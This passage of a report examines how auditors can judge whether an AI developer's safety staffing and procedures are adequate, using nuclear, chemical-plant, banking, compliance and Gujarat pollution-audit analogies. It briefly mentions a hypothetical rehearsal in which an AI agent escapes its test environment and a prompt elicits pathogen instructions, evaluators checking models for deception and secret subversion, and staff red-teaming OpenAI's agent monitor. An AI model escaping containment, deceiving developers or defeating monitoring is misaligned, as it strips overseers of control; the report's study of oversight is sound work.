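These tests also raise a question of consent. The ethics committee for the Norwegian trial treated it as an improvement to the service and did not require the patients' consent. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* discusses whether such trials should count as research. But the Norwegian trial added a precaution, whereas an AI developer that removed one would be putting strangers at risk to find out whether it could save money.

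A developer can learn most of the same things more safely. It can keep the check while it tries out a replacement, as Boeing did with its device for measuring wing gaps, until it knows which defects only the old check catches. It can plant faults in a copy of the system that the public can't reach. It can also drop the check first for products that don't have the risk.

These tests may not be enough to show that a check against a very rare disaster is worth its $3 million a year, and the developer may have to keep paying for it without proof. But it doesn't have to keep every procedure that is labeled as preventing a catastrophe. If a reviewer signs a form the week after the launch, and nobody reads the form or uses it later, the company can drop it without running a trial.

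## How can an auditor judge whether safety staffing is too small or too large?

Dropping a pointless form saves a few hours of work, but the company still has to decide how many people its remaining safety work needs. Idle time is a poor guide to that number, especially when work arrives unpredictably and can't wait.

### Why a good reviewer is often idle

Imagine one person who reviews the test results for every new release. Results arrive at random, some reviews take much longer than others, and she deals with them in order. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait before she starts on a new set of results is

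ρ / (1 − ρ)

times the length of an average review, where ρ is the share of her time that she is busy. At 70 per cent busy, the wait is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 review lengths. At 95 per cent it is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The wait grows so quickly because she can't save up quiet hours for later, and with only 5 per cent of her time free she takes very long to clear the backlog from one busy week.

Suppose an average review takes two working days and the launch is ten working days after the results arrive. She has to start within eight days to leave time for an average review. In the same model, the share of reviews she can't start by then is ρ × exp(−4(1 − ρ)).

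| Share of time busy | Average wait | Reviews that start too late |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 days | 7 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 4.7 days | 21 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 18 days | 60 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 38 days | 78 per cent |

If the company won't move its launch dates, she has to skip or shorten some reviews, and shortening them is worryingly effective at reducing delays. If she is busy 95 per cent of the time and cuts the average review from two days to a day and a half, she would be busy 71 per cent of the time and the average wait would fall from 38 days to less than four. A manager looking at her records would see that she usually meets her deadlines and has more than a quarter of her time free, and might conclude that she doesn't have enough to do.

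A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average wait to just over half a day and return every review to its full length. But more than half the time, each reviewer would have nothing to review.

The model overstates delays when a company plans its releases well. If results came on a fixed timetable and every review took exactly two days, one reviewer could be busy 95 per cent of the time and never keep anyone waiting. Reviewers can also spend quiet hours building new tests, as long as they can drop that work at once. The model also doesn't justify idle time for someone who writes an annual report, because the deadline is known a year ahead.

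### The nuclear baseline

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, expects each nuclear site to justify its staffing in writing. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) explains how to do this. A nuclear baseline is a company's demonstration that it has the structure, people and skills to manage nuclear safety in normal operation, periods of change and emergencies.

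The company first lists every role that could affect nuclear safety, including roles where a mistake might do no harm for years, such as writing safety documents. The list must cover workers as well as supervisors, because a maintenance worker can also cause an accident. For each role, the company states how many people it needs and why, then compares that number with how many it has. One person can hold several roles if there is time for all of them and they don't conflict. For example, nobody should both run an activity and oversee it.

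The company also allows for leave, training and sickness. If people are available for 80 per cent of their working time, four full-time jobs need five people (4/0.8). If the company is short of staff, it needs a stopgap and a credible plan, which may involve delaying work instead of recruiting.

The company then does a vulnerability analysis, looking for work that only one person can do, contractors it could lose, and experts who are about to retire. Afterwards it watches for signs of strain, such as backlogs, excessive hours and poor work. ONR relies on these indicators because analysing every task in detail would be impracticable. At an AI developer, reviewers could keep the backlog down by shortening their reviews, so the auditor would also need to check the quality of the reviews.

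The baseline matters most when somebody wants to change it. Under Licence Condition 36, a nuclear company must maintain adequate staff and money, and control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. It assesses a proposed cut against the baseline before making it. Several small changes can add up to one that needs a review, and so can extra duties that leave somebody with less time for safety. For large reorganisations, ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) covers a strategy paper, an overall assessment and further assessments for carrying out the change. OpenAI's decision to put different senior people in charge of cyber and biological risks would probably have needed an assessment under a rule like Licence Condition 36, even if nobody lost a job.

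The weakness is that the company writes its own baseline. ONR won't accept current staffing as adequate just because it is the current level, but it allows a well-established company to cite a record of good performance at that level. NASA could have cited such a record at the end of 2002, about a month before the Columbia disaster.

### Rehearsing emergencies at chemical plants

Around 2000, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, noticed that chemical companies were cutting the teams that run their plants, and commissioned a method for checking whether the remaining staff could cope. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) found that accident reports seldom name staffing as a cause, perhaps because investigators take it as given. The method therefore tests whether a team could handle hypothetical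 accidents.

Assessors choose several scenarios, including the worst disaster, an incident that could escalate and a smaller problem that would keep everyone very busy. For each, they specify who is on duty, where those people are and how much time they have. A plant with fewer people at night may need a separate night assessment.

The operators then work through eight sets of mostly yes-or-no questions. For example, if nobody is in the control room, how long could that last, and could a problem become unrecoverable in that time? What if the operator falls over out in the plant? If an alarm is supposed to reach him there, can it fail, and is there a backup? A team with no good answer fails the scenario. The last set covers what happens if another alarm goes off while the operator is still dealing with the first.

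In one trial, the assessors considered a contractor who causes a toxic gas leak and goes to the control room to report it. The only operator was often outside, so the contractor might find nobody there. Contractors were supposed to call site security, and the two the assessors questioned knew this. To make sure others knew too, the staff proposed a reminder notice and a question in the weekly audits. A harder problem was how anyone would notice an alarm at night if the lone operator was hurt.

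A plant that fails a scenario may need a better alarm, or to have someone else answer the telephone, rather than more people.

The second part of the method rates training, fatigue, management and other conditions on ladders that run from poor to best practice. A plant must fully meet each rung before it can be rated higher, and the ratings aren't added up because a good total could hide a serious weakness. One ladder covers whether operators are willing to take expensive action. For an acceptable rating, operators must not fear a reprimand for a costly shutdown that they felt was justified but that turns out to be unnecessary. AI developers could ask whether their staff would fear a reprimand for delaying a launch in the same circumstances.

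A company planning a staffing change rates its present and proposed arrangements, then revises the plan until the new ratings are at least as good. It checks again within six months of the change. On its *Human factors* web page, HSE calls the report essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change.

Brabazon and Conlin designed the method to show when a team is too small, not to calculate the best size, so a plant with five times the operators it needed could pass easily. An auditor can adapt it to look for excess by removing people from the scenarios one at a time until the team fails, but passing a handful of scenarios doesn't prove that the smaller team is safe.

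The evidence for the method is also limited. The trials used only a sample of scenarios and were meant to show that people could apply the method, not that it prevented accidents. One participant at an industry seminar called the method very subjective and dependent on the auditor.

The report also describes nuclear control-room experiments in Finland and Norway, in which crews of different sizes faced five kinds of accident. Larger crews seemed to do better when operators had to piece the situation together from separate readings, but an extra person seemed to add little when computerised displays had already combined the information. Computerisation also increased workload, especially in small crews. A developer with better software for analysing test results may therefore need fewer people to read them, but it should measure their workload before cutting staff.

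### The rank of bank risk officers

Having enough people is of little use if none of them can stop anything, as with the safety staff at NASA's meetings about Columbia. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied this at American banks. They ignored the number of risk staff and built an index of how powerful and independent the risk function was, using six facts about each bank in each year:

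- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was one of the bank's executive officers
- whether the officer was among its five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average

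They combined these into a weighted score for each of 72 listed banking companies, which held 78 per cent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They measured extreme losses as the average loss on each bank's shares during its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7 per cent.

Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score had smaller extreme losses the following year. A score one standard deviation higher went with losses 5.4 per cent smaller, which would take the typical loss from 4.7 to about 4.4 per cent. When the researchers compared each bank only with its own record, the reduction was 13.2 per cent. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

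By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished strong banks from weak ones. In 2009, the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of the banks.

The cause is uncertain, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting caution, but a bank that becomes more cautious after a scare might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes couldn't explain the whole result, though they admit the two explanations are very difficult to separate. They also found that the banks hit hardest by the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years and had not strengthened them more than other banks did. This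 suggests that a bank's culture shapes both its risks and its controls.

Another difficulty is that the study measured losses to shareholders, not harm to outsiders. It gives auditors good reason to check the rank and pay of a developer's safety staff, but it doesn't establish that promoting them would make the developer's models safer.

### Auditing a team of 14

These methods apply to AI developers only by analogy. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 14 safety staff, each available for about 40 weeks a year after leave, sickness and training. The auditor lists their tasks and finds out how many weeks of work each takes. For work that arrives unpredictably, she wants people busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, or 28 weeks each. Reports have known deadlines, so she allows 95 per cent, or 38 weeks. She also wants at least two people able to do each task that can't wait for someone to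 return from holiday.

| Task | Weeks of work a year | People in post | People needed on workload alone | People needed after the full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological tests | 80 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cyber tests | 80 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Release review | 38 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Incident response | 16 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reports | 190 | 5 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 404 | 14 | 14 | 12 or 13 |

The team seems to be exactly the right size if judged on workload alone. The release reviewer needs help, but the two incident responders together are busy only 20 per cent of the time, so the team could do without one of them.

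Before the company makes that cut, the auditor tests it by rehearsing two emergencies at once. The company has about six emergencies a year, and each occupies one responder for a week. The other ten weeks go to drills and follow-up. If emergencies are independent, a new one will start while another is under way about twice every three years, but three will overlap only about once in 27 years. Staffing for two therefore makes sense, although a single bad launch could cause several emergencies together. If the second responder costs $500,000 a year, the post is worth its cost if it prevents more than about $770,000 of harm per overlap.

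The rehearsal is set on a Friday evening. An AI agent escapes its closed test environment, and 20 minutes later an outside researcher reports a prompt that makes the public model explain how to grow a pathogen. Experienced and new staff talk through what they would do, led by someone from outside the team. One responder cuts off the agent's access. The other writes a new filter but can't switch it on, because only the release reviewer can approve it and she is on a plane for six hours. The company can fix this by authorising a second person to approve filters, without hiring anyone.

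The auditor repeats the exercise with one responder. Nobody answers the pathogen report until the agent is under control, and by then the wording has spread online. The second responder is therefore reserve capacity, and the proposed cut fails the test. A cyber tester is trained to stand in when either responder is away. One of the report writers is also useful, because he takes calls from executives and outside organisations so that the responders can work.

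The five report writers are busy almost all the time. Over a month, the auditor messages each of them at 40 random moments to ask what they are working on. In 120 of the 200 answers, the writer is preparing a weekly risk dashboard for three committees, so the true share of their time is probably within 7 percentage points of 60 per cent. People may adjust their answers when they know someone is checking, so she compares the answers with the documents the writers produced. She then traces the dashboard as she would any other procedure, and finds that the committees already get the same figures from the testers and that nobody has used the dashboard for a decision in the past year.

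About 114 of the 190 weeks spent on reports are therefore unproductive overhead. The remaining 76 weeks of work require two people, or perhaps three if the sample is slightly off. The excess staff are among the busiest people on the team.

The auditor also checks whether the reviewer can act on what she finds. On paper, she can hold a release for five days without anyone's permission. But the executive in charge of launches sets her bonus, and she admits that this has made her hesitate. The company should have someone else set her bonus before it hires a second reviewer, who might otherwise hesitate for the same reason.

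The auditor finds that the team is too small for release review, about right for testing and incidents, and too large for reports. The company should stop producing the dashboard, remove two of the five writing posts and hire a reviewer, which would leave the team with 13 people. Before choosing which posts to remove, it should check whether any of the writers knows something that nobody else does. One of them is the only employee who knows how to retrieve old test results, so he should stay at least until he has taught somebody else.

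The company should also keep the third surplus writer until it repeats the assessment six months later. If the remaining reports are still on time and nobody has missed the dashboard, the company can cut that post too.

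## Can audits tell the difference, or do they add to the problem?

The auditor of that imaginary team could interrupt each report writer 40 times, rehearse an emergency and get the release reviewer to talk about her bonus. Outsiders have rarely had that much freedom at a real AI developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessments at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. They mainly tested what the model could do and, increasingly, whether it tended to deceive people. They paid comparatively little attention to safety culture or how companies made decisions about risk, so their reports were unlikely to show whether a safety job was useful.

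An early exception was METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its own models might commit sabotage. METR's reviewers read the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, sent written questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that, for a report Anthropic published in February 2026, the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

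The internal critique is the most useful of these documents for judging safety staff. If the final report dropped an argument that the critique had objected to, the internal reviewers probably had some effect. But METR was checking Anthropic's claims about its models, not whether Anthropic had the right safety staff. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

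### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine a whole company, using confidential information, mainly because an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor who finds that specialists carefully test a developer's best-known model might never learn that engineers inside the company use a more capable model that nobody has tested.

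To avoid such errors, auditors would look at governance records, interview staff and check how the company divides its computing power. Computing records are particularly good evidence of a safety team's resources. An auditor could have used them to find out quickly how much of the promised 20 per cent of computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received.

How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much she sees and how far she has to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. The last column of the table applies them to a company's second release reviewer. The costs are rough estimates.

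| Level | Length and cost | Evidence about staff and procedures | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Organisation chart, the company's written statements, interviews with key staff | The post exists and has a role in the release policy |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Release checklists, decision records, computing records, interviews across departments | In a sample of launches, the reviewer saw the results before the decision |
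| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Any record or process, internal messages about safety, major decisions as they happen | The reviewer's objections do, or don't, change launches across the company |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus several audit teams, surprise inspections and logs that reveal tampering | The same, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors |

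The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are much less likely to catch fraud. At AAL-1, an auditor who asks whether reviewers read the raw transcripts may have to accept the company's word. At AAL-2, she can compare the answer with logs for a few launches but has to assume those launches were typical.

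A higher assurance level gives more confidence in an audit's answer, but it doesn't make the question more useful. One of the proposal's examples of an AAL-2 conclusion is that a company followed its release gate. An auditor could reach that conclusion even if the gate's reviewer signs a summary page within minutes and has no power to delay anything. The audit would cost $1 million and establish only that the reviewer signed on time. To find out whether the reviewer's post is overhead, the auditor would have to use the same records to check what the signature had ever changed.

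The levels are also much better suited to finding too little safety work than too much. In the imaginary audit of 14 people, the company ended up with one fewer post. If that saves $500,000 a year, a $1 million audit would take two years to pay for itself through savings alone, so the main reason to buy one would have to be the risks it uncovers. The proposal's contributors include people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which do this kind of work. Their experience makes the proposal better informed, but their organisations could also benefit if companies adopted it.

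### What the rules require

None of the main rules for frontier developers sets a minimum number of safety staff. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to giving the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture and, with some exceptions, to having independent outsiders evaluate their models.

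An auditor will struggle to check whether a company has an "appropriate" number of staff unless the company has explained that number in writing, as British nuclear sites must. An outside evaluation of a model is also much narrower than an audit of the company that built it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Outsiders can therefore read what a developer promises about its procedures, but neither law requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

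California's governor signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, later in 2026. The original version of SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that met their standards. The original version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither original version required developers to have an audit.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only one of the three states' laws that requires independent audits. The law applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year.

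Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes away. It must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed and empowered senior people to implement them. A thorough auditor could ask who sets the release reviewer's bonus. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the law as a move from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to demonstrate that the processes work as intended.

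That may be too generous, because a process can work exactly as intended and still achieve nothing. The companies also write the frameworks themselves. If one developer promises ten demanding tests before every launch and completes nine, while another promises two easy tests and completes both, the auditor has to report a deviation at the first and can give the second a clean report. Over time, this would encourage companies to promise less. The law discourages this a little by requiring a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so OpenAI would have had to justify a change like dropping its promise to test fine-tuned models.

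Employees can tell auditors things that aren't in any record. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois requires large developers to keep an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns and to send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

At the federal level there is only a voluntary promise. In an accord signed at the White House in September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that without uniform rules, evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also broad, because an auditor might examine the whole company while an evaluator might test one model for a week.

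### Questions that expose a paper programme

American prosecutors have faced a similar problem with corporate compliance departments, whose job is to prevent crimes such as bribery. A company accused of a crime often points to its large compliance programme, and prosecutors have to decide whether the programme was genuine. In its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, last substantially revised in 2024, the US Justice Department tells them to consider whether the programme was well designed, had enough resources and authority, and worked in practice.

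Many of the more specific questions need little adaptation for safety work at an AI developer.

| Question | Evidence at an AI developer | Sign of a paper programme |
|---|---|---|
| Did managers refuse requests for resources, and why? | The safety team's budget requests and the replies | Managers refused without asking which tests would stop |
| Did a concern ever stop or change a deal? | Launch plans from before and after serious findings | Every launch went ahead unchanged |
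| How do the staff's rank, pay and turnover compare with other departments'? | Personnel records | Reviewers are junior to the people they review and soon leave |
| Can the staff get the data they need? | Access permissions and logs | Reviewers receive summaries but can't open transcripts |
| What did the company change after something went wrong? | Incident reports and later tests | The company added a form and never checked whether it would have helped |

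The 2024 revision also includes a question about whether a company gives its compliance staff technology comparable to what it uses to make money. An auditor could ask whether a safety team waits three weeks for computing power that a product team gets the same day.

These questions are harder to answer with a policy document than "Do you have a release reviewer?", but the answers can still mislead. A company whose reviews never change a launch may have good models, or engineers who fix problems before the review. Managers may also have been right to refuse a team's request, for example if it wanted another writer for a dashboard that nobody used.

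Prosecutors can compel a company to hand over documents. They also arrive after a suspected crime, so they know which failure to trace, though hindsight can bias their judgment. An AI auditor usually lacks both advantages, and one who arrives in a year without a serious incident has to choose a few findings or near misses to trace instead.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees. By the end of November, only METR's arrangement at Anthropic came close to meeting that promise.

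Six METR staff have employee-level access at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly object to them. These terms would allow METR to examine how Anthropic makes launch decisions, though the reviews METR published in October and November dealt with misalignment and automated research.

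Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's four evaluators have narrower assignments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Apollo Research will study models that might secretly subvert their developers. None of these assignments covers whether OpenAI has enough safety staff or whether its release reviewers can delay a launch, so they would be unlikely to settle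 the dispute over the Preparedness team.

They don't address California's main complaint either. In November the state sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Testing a model would not be a good way to find out whether OpenAI has such a culture.

Apollo's terms also restrict its use of what employees tell it, which is the kind of evidence that matters most here. As quoted by thezvi, the terms bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. For example, a reviewer might tell Apollo that she has held back objections because the head of launches sets her bonus. Pay records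 could show who sets it, but only she knows that it made her hesitate.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use. If assessors find a weak procedure, the published report should still describe how it worked when they arrived. Otherwise readers will learn that the company has a good procedure, but not that it went without one for, say, two years.

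Evaluators also differ in whether they take payment from developers. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is leading another of the embedded evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing ties of this kind. Accenture's staff may be honest, but a harsh report could cost their employer much more than the audit fee.

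### When the audit becomes overhead

Some researchers think audits are largely a ritual. The accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely observe good work directly, so they check an organisation's records and the systems that are supposed to produce good work. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Sometimes they comply only symbolically. In other cases the audit changes the work itself, because people start to prefer tasks that leave a tidy record.

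Audits could easily add to the problem at an AI developer. The imaginary team's weekly risk dashboard took up three of its five report writers and influenced no decisions. But if an auditor asks for proof that senior committees receive regular information about risk, 52 dashboards a year are excellent proof. The company then has a reason to keep all three posts, because the audit has made a wasteful habit look legally necessary. Evaluators might also choose a test with 200 fixed questions over an open-ended search for new dangers, because the fixed test gives the auditor a score to check.

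Studies of workplace safety audits describe similar problems. In 2011 Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe identified several weaknesses, including paperwork for its own sake, the difficulty of scoring safety, and auditors who lacked independence or competence. In *Safety Audits Differently*, Hummerdal reports that practitioners told him audits encourage staff to create an acceptable picture of their work, and that accidents still happen on projects with good audit results. These accounts don't show how often audits fail. Accidents after a good audit also prove little by themselves, since even an excellent audit could only make them less likely.

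Ben Hutchinson and his co-authors called the problem an "audit masquerade" in a 2024 study. Bateman, writing for the New Zealand magazine Safeguard, summarises Hutchinson's research as finding that health and safety audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that come before a disaster, and were more a source of comfort than a way of finding serious problems. NASA in 2002 and Boeing before the door plug blowout both had many people whose job was to check things, so it is at least plausible that checking can reassure people without protecting them.

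An audit's corrective actions are good evidence of whether it improved safety at an AI developer or added overhead. If 34 of 40 actions update a document or add a signature, and only six change a test, a safeguard or somebody's authority, the audit has mostly produced more administrative work. The count can't settle the question, though, because one of the 34 might be important. Boeing workers did not create a record of removing a door plug, so no inspector checked it, and a finding about missing records at that factory could have been the most valuable one in an audit report. The auditor therefore has to explain how each action would prevent harm, as she would for any other procedure.

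Outside checks of AI developers can test safety measures directly instead of reviewing paperwork. METR's *Updates* describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, and probably learned more about the system than they would have from its policy documents. A staffing plan is harder to test this way, but rehearsing an emergency comes close.

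### How Gujarat got its auditors to tell the truth

The best evidence that a ritual audit can become a useful one comes from a two-year experiment involving polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required yearly environmental audits of the factories most likely to pollute. Each factory in the study would normally choose and pay its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

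In practice, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and the system looked very much like unproductive overhead. People in the industry said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them all. The regulator didn't trust the reports and gave them little more than a formal review. Factory owners then asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

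The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 per cent chance of such a back-check.
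- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The reform cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, leaving roughly 6 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest people.

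A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that factories in the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, than the others. The dirtiest factories made the biggest reductions. They had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations.

The experiment can't show which change helped most, because every factory in the reformed system got all four. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but it comes from outside the randomized comparison. A law that copied only one of the changes might get much less than a quarter of the benefit, or nearly all of it.

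The audit rules and commitments for AI contain few of these features.

| Feature in Gujarat | Illinois law | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, the developer chooses | No, the companies choose | Standard terms to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, and independently selected teams at AAL-4 |
| Flat fee from a central fund | No, the developer pays, but can't make payment depend on the result | No, Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR takes no payment | Payment from someone other than the developer at AAL-3 |
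| Unannounced back-checks | No | No public commitment | An oversight body that can inspect the audit itself at AAL-3 |
| More pay for accurate reports | No | No public commitment | Consequences for negligent or misleading audits |

Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like the one Anthropic has with Accenture would count. Even under a strict reading, the auditor would still want the developer to hire her again next year. Auditors under Gujarat's old system had the same incentive, as do garages that test cars for drivers who can go elsewhere.

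OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. These are useful, but Gujarat's experience with qualifications and time limits is a reason not to rely on such rules alone.

The reform would be harder to copy in AI. The 473 factories needed broadly similar audits, so any qualified team could do them. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, and some of them do business with the companies they would examine. If one of four competent auditors had a commercial tie to the developer, a regulator could exclude it and choose at random among the other three. Developers would probably object to showing their secrets to an auditor they didn't choose, although Illinois already lets developers control how auditors handle sensitive material.

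Back-checks might be the easiest feature to add, because developers could still choose their auditors. Suppose an auditor says she has reproduced 50 of a developer's test results, but made up five of them. If a regulator picks ten of the 50 at random and has another team rerun them, the chance of catching at least one of the five is about 69 per cent. The developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the model, so that a later update couldn't explain a different score.

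Back-checking an audit works for a test score much as it does for smoke from a chimney, because a second team can repeat the measurement. Some procedural facts are also easy to recheck, such as whether a reviewer opened the transcripts before signing. A judgement that staff feel free to object to a launch is much harder to recheck. Two honest auditors could interview the same ten people and disagree, and the people might answer the second auditor more cautiously after seeing what happened to the first report. For such judgements, a back-check can establish only whether the auditor held the interviews and reported them fairly.
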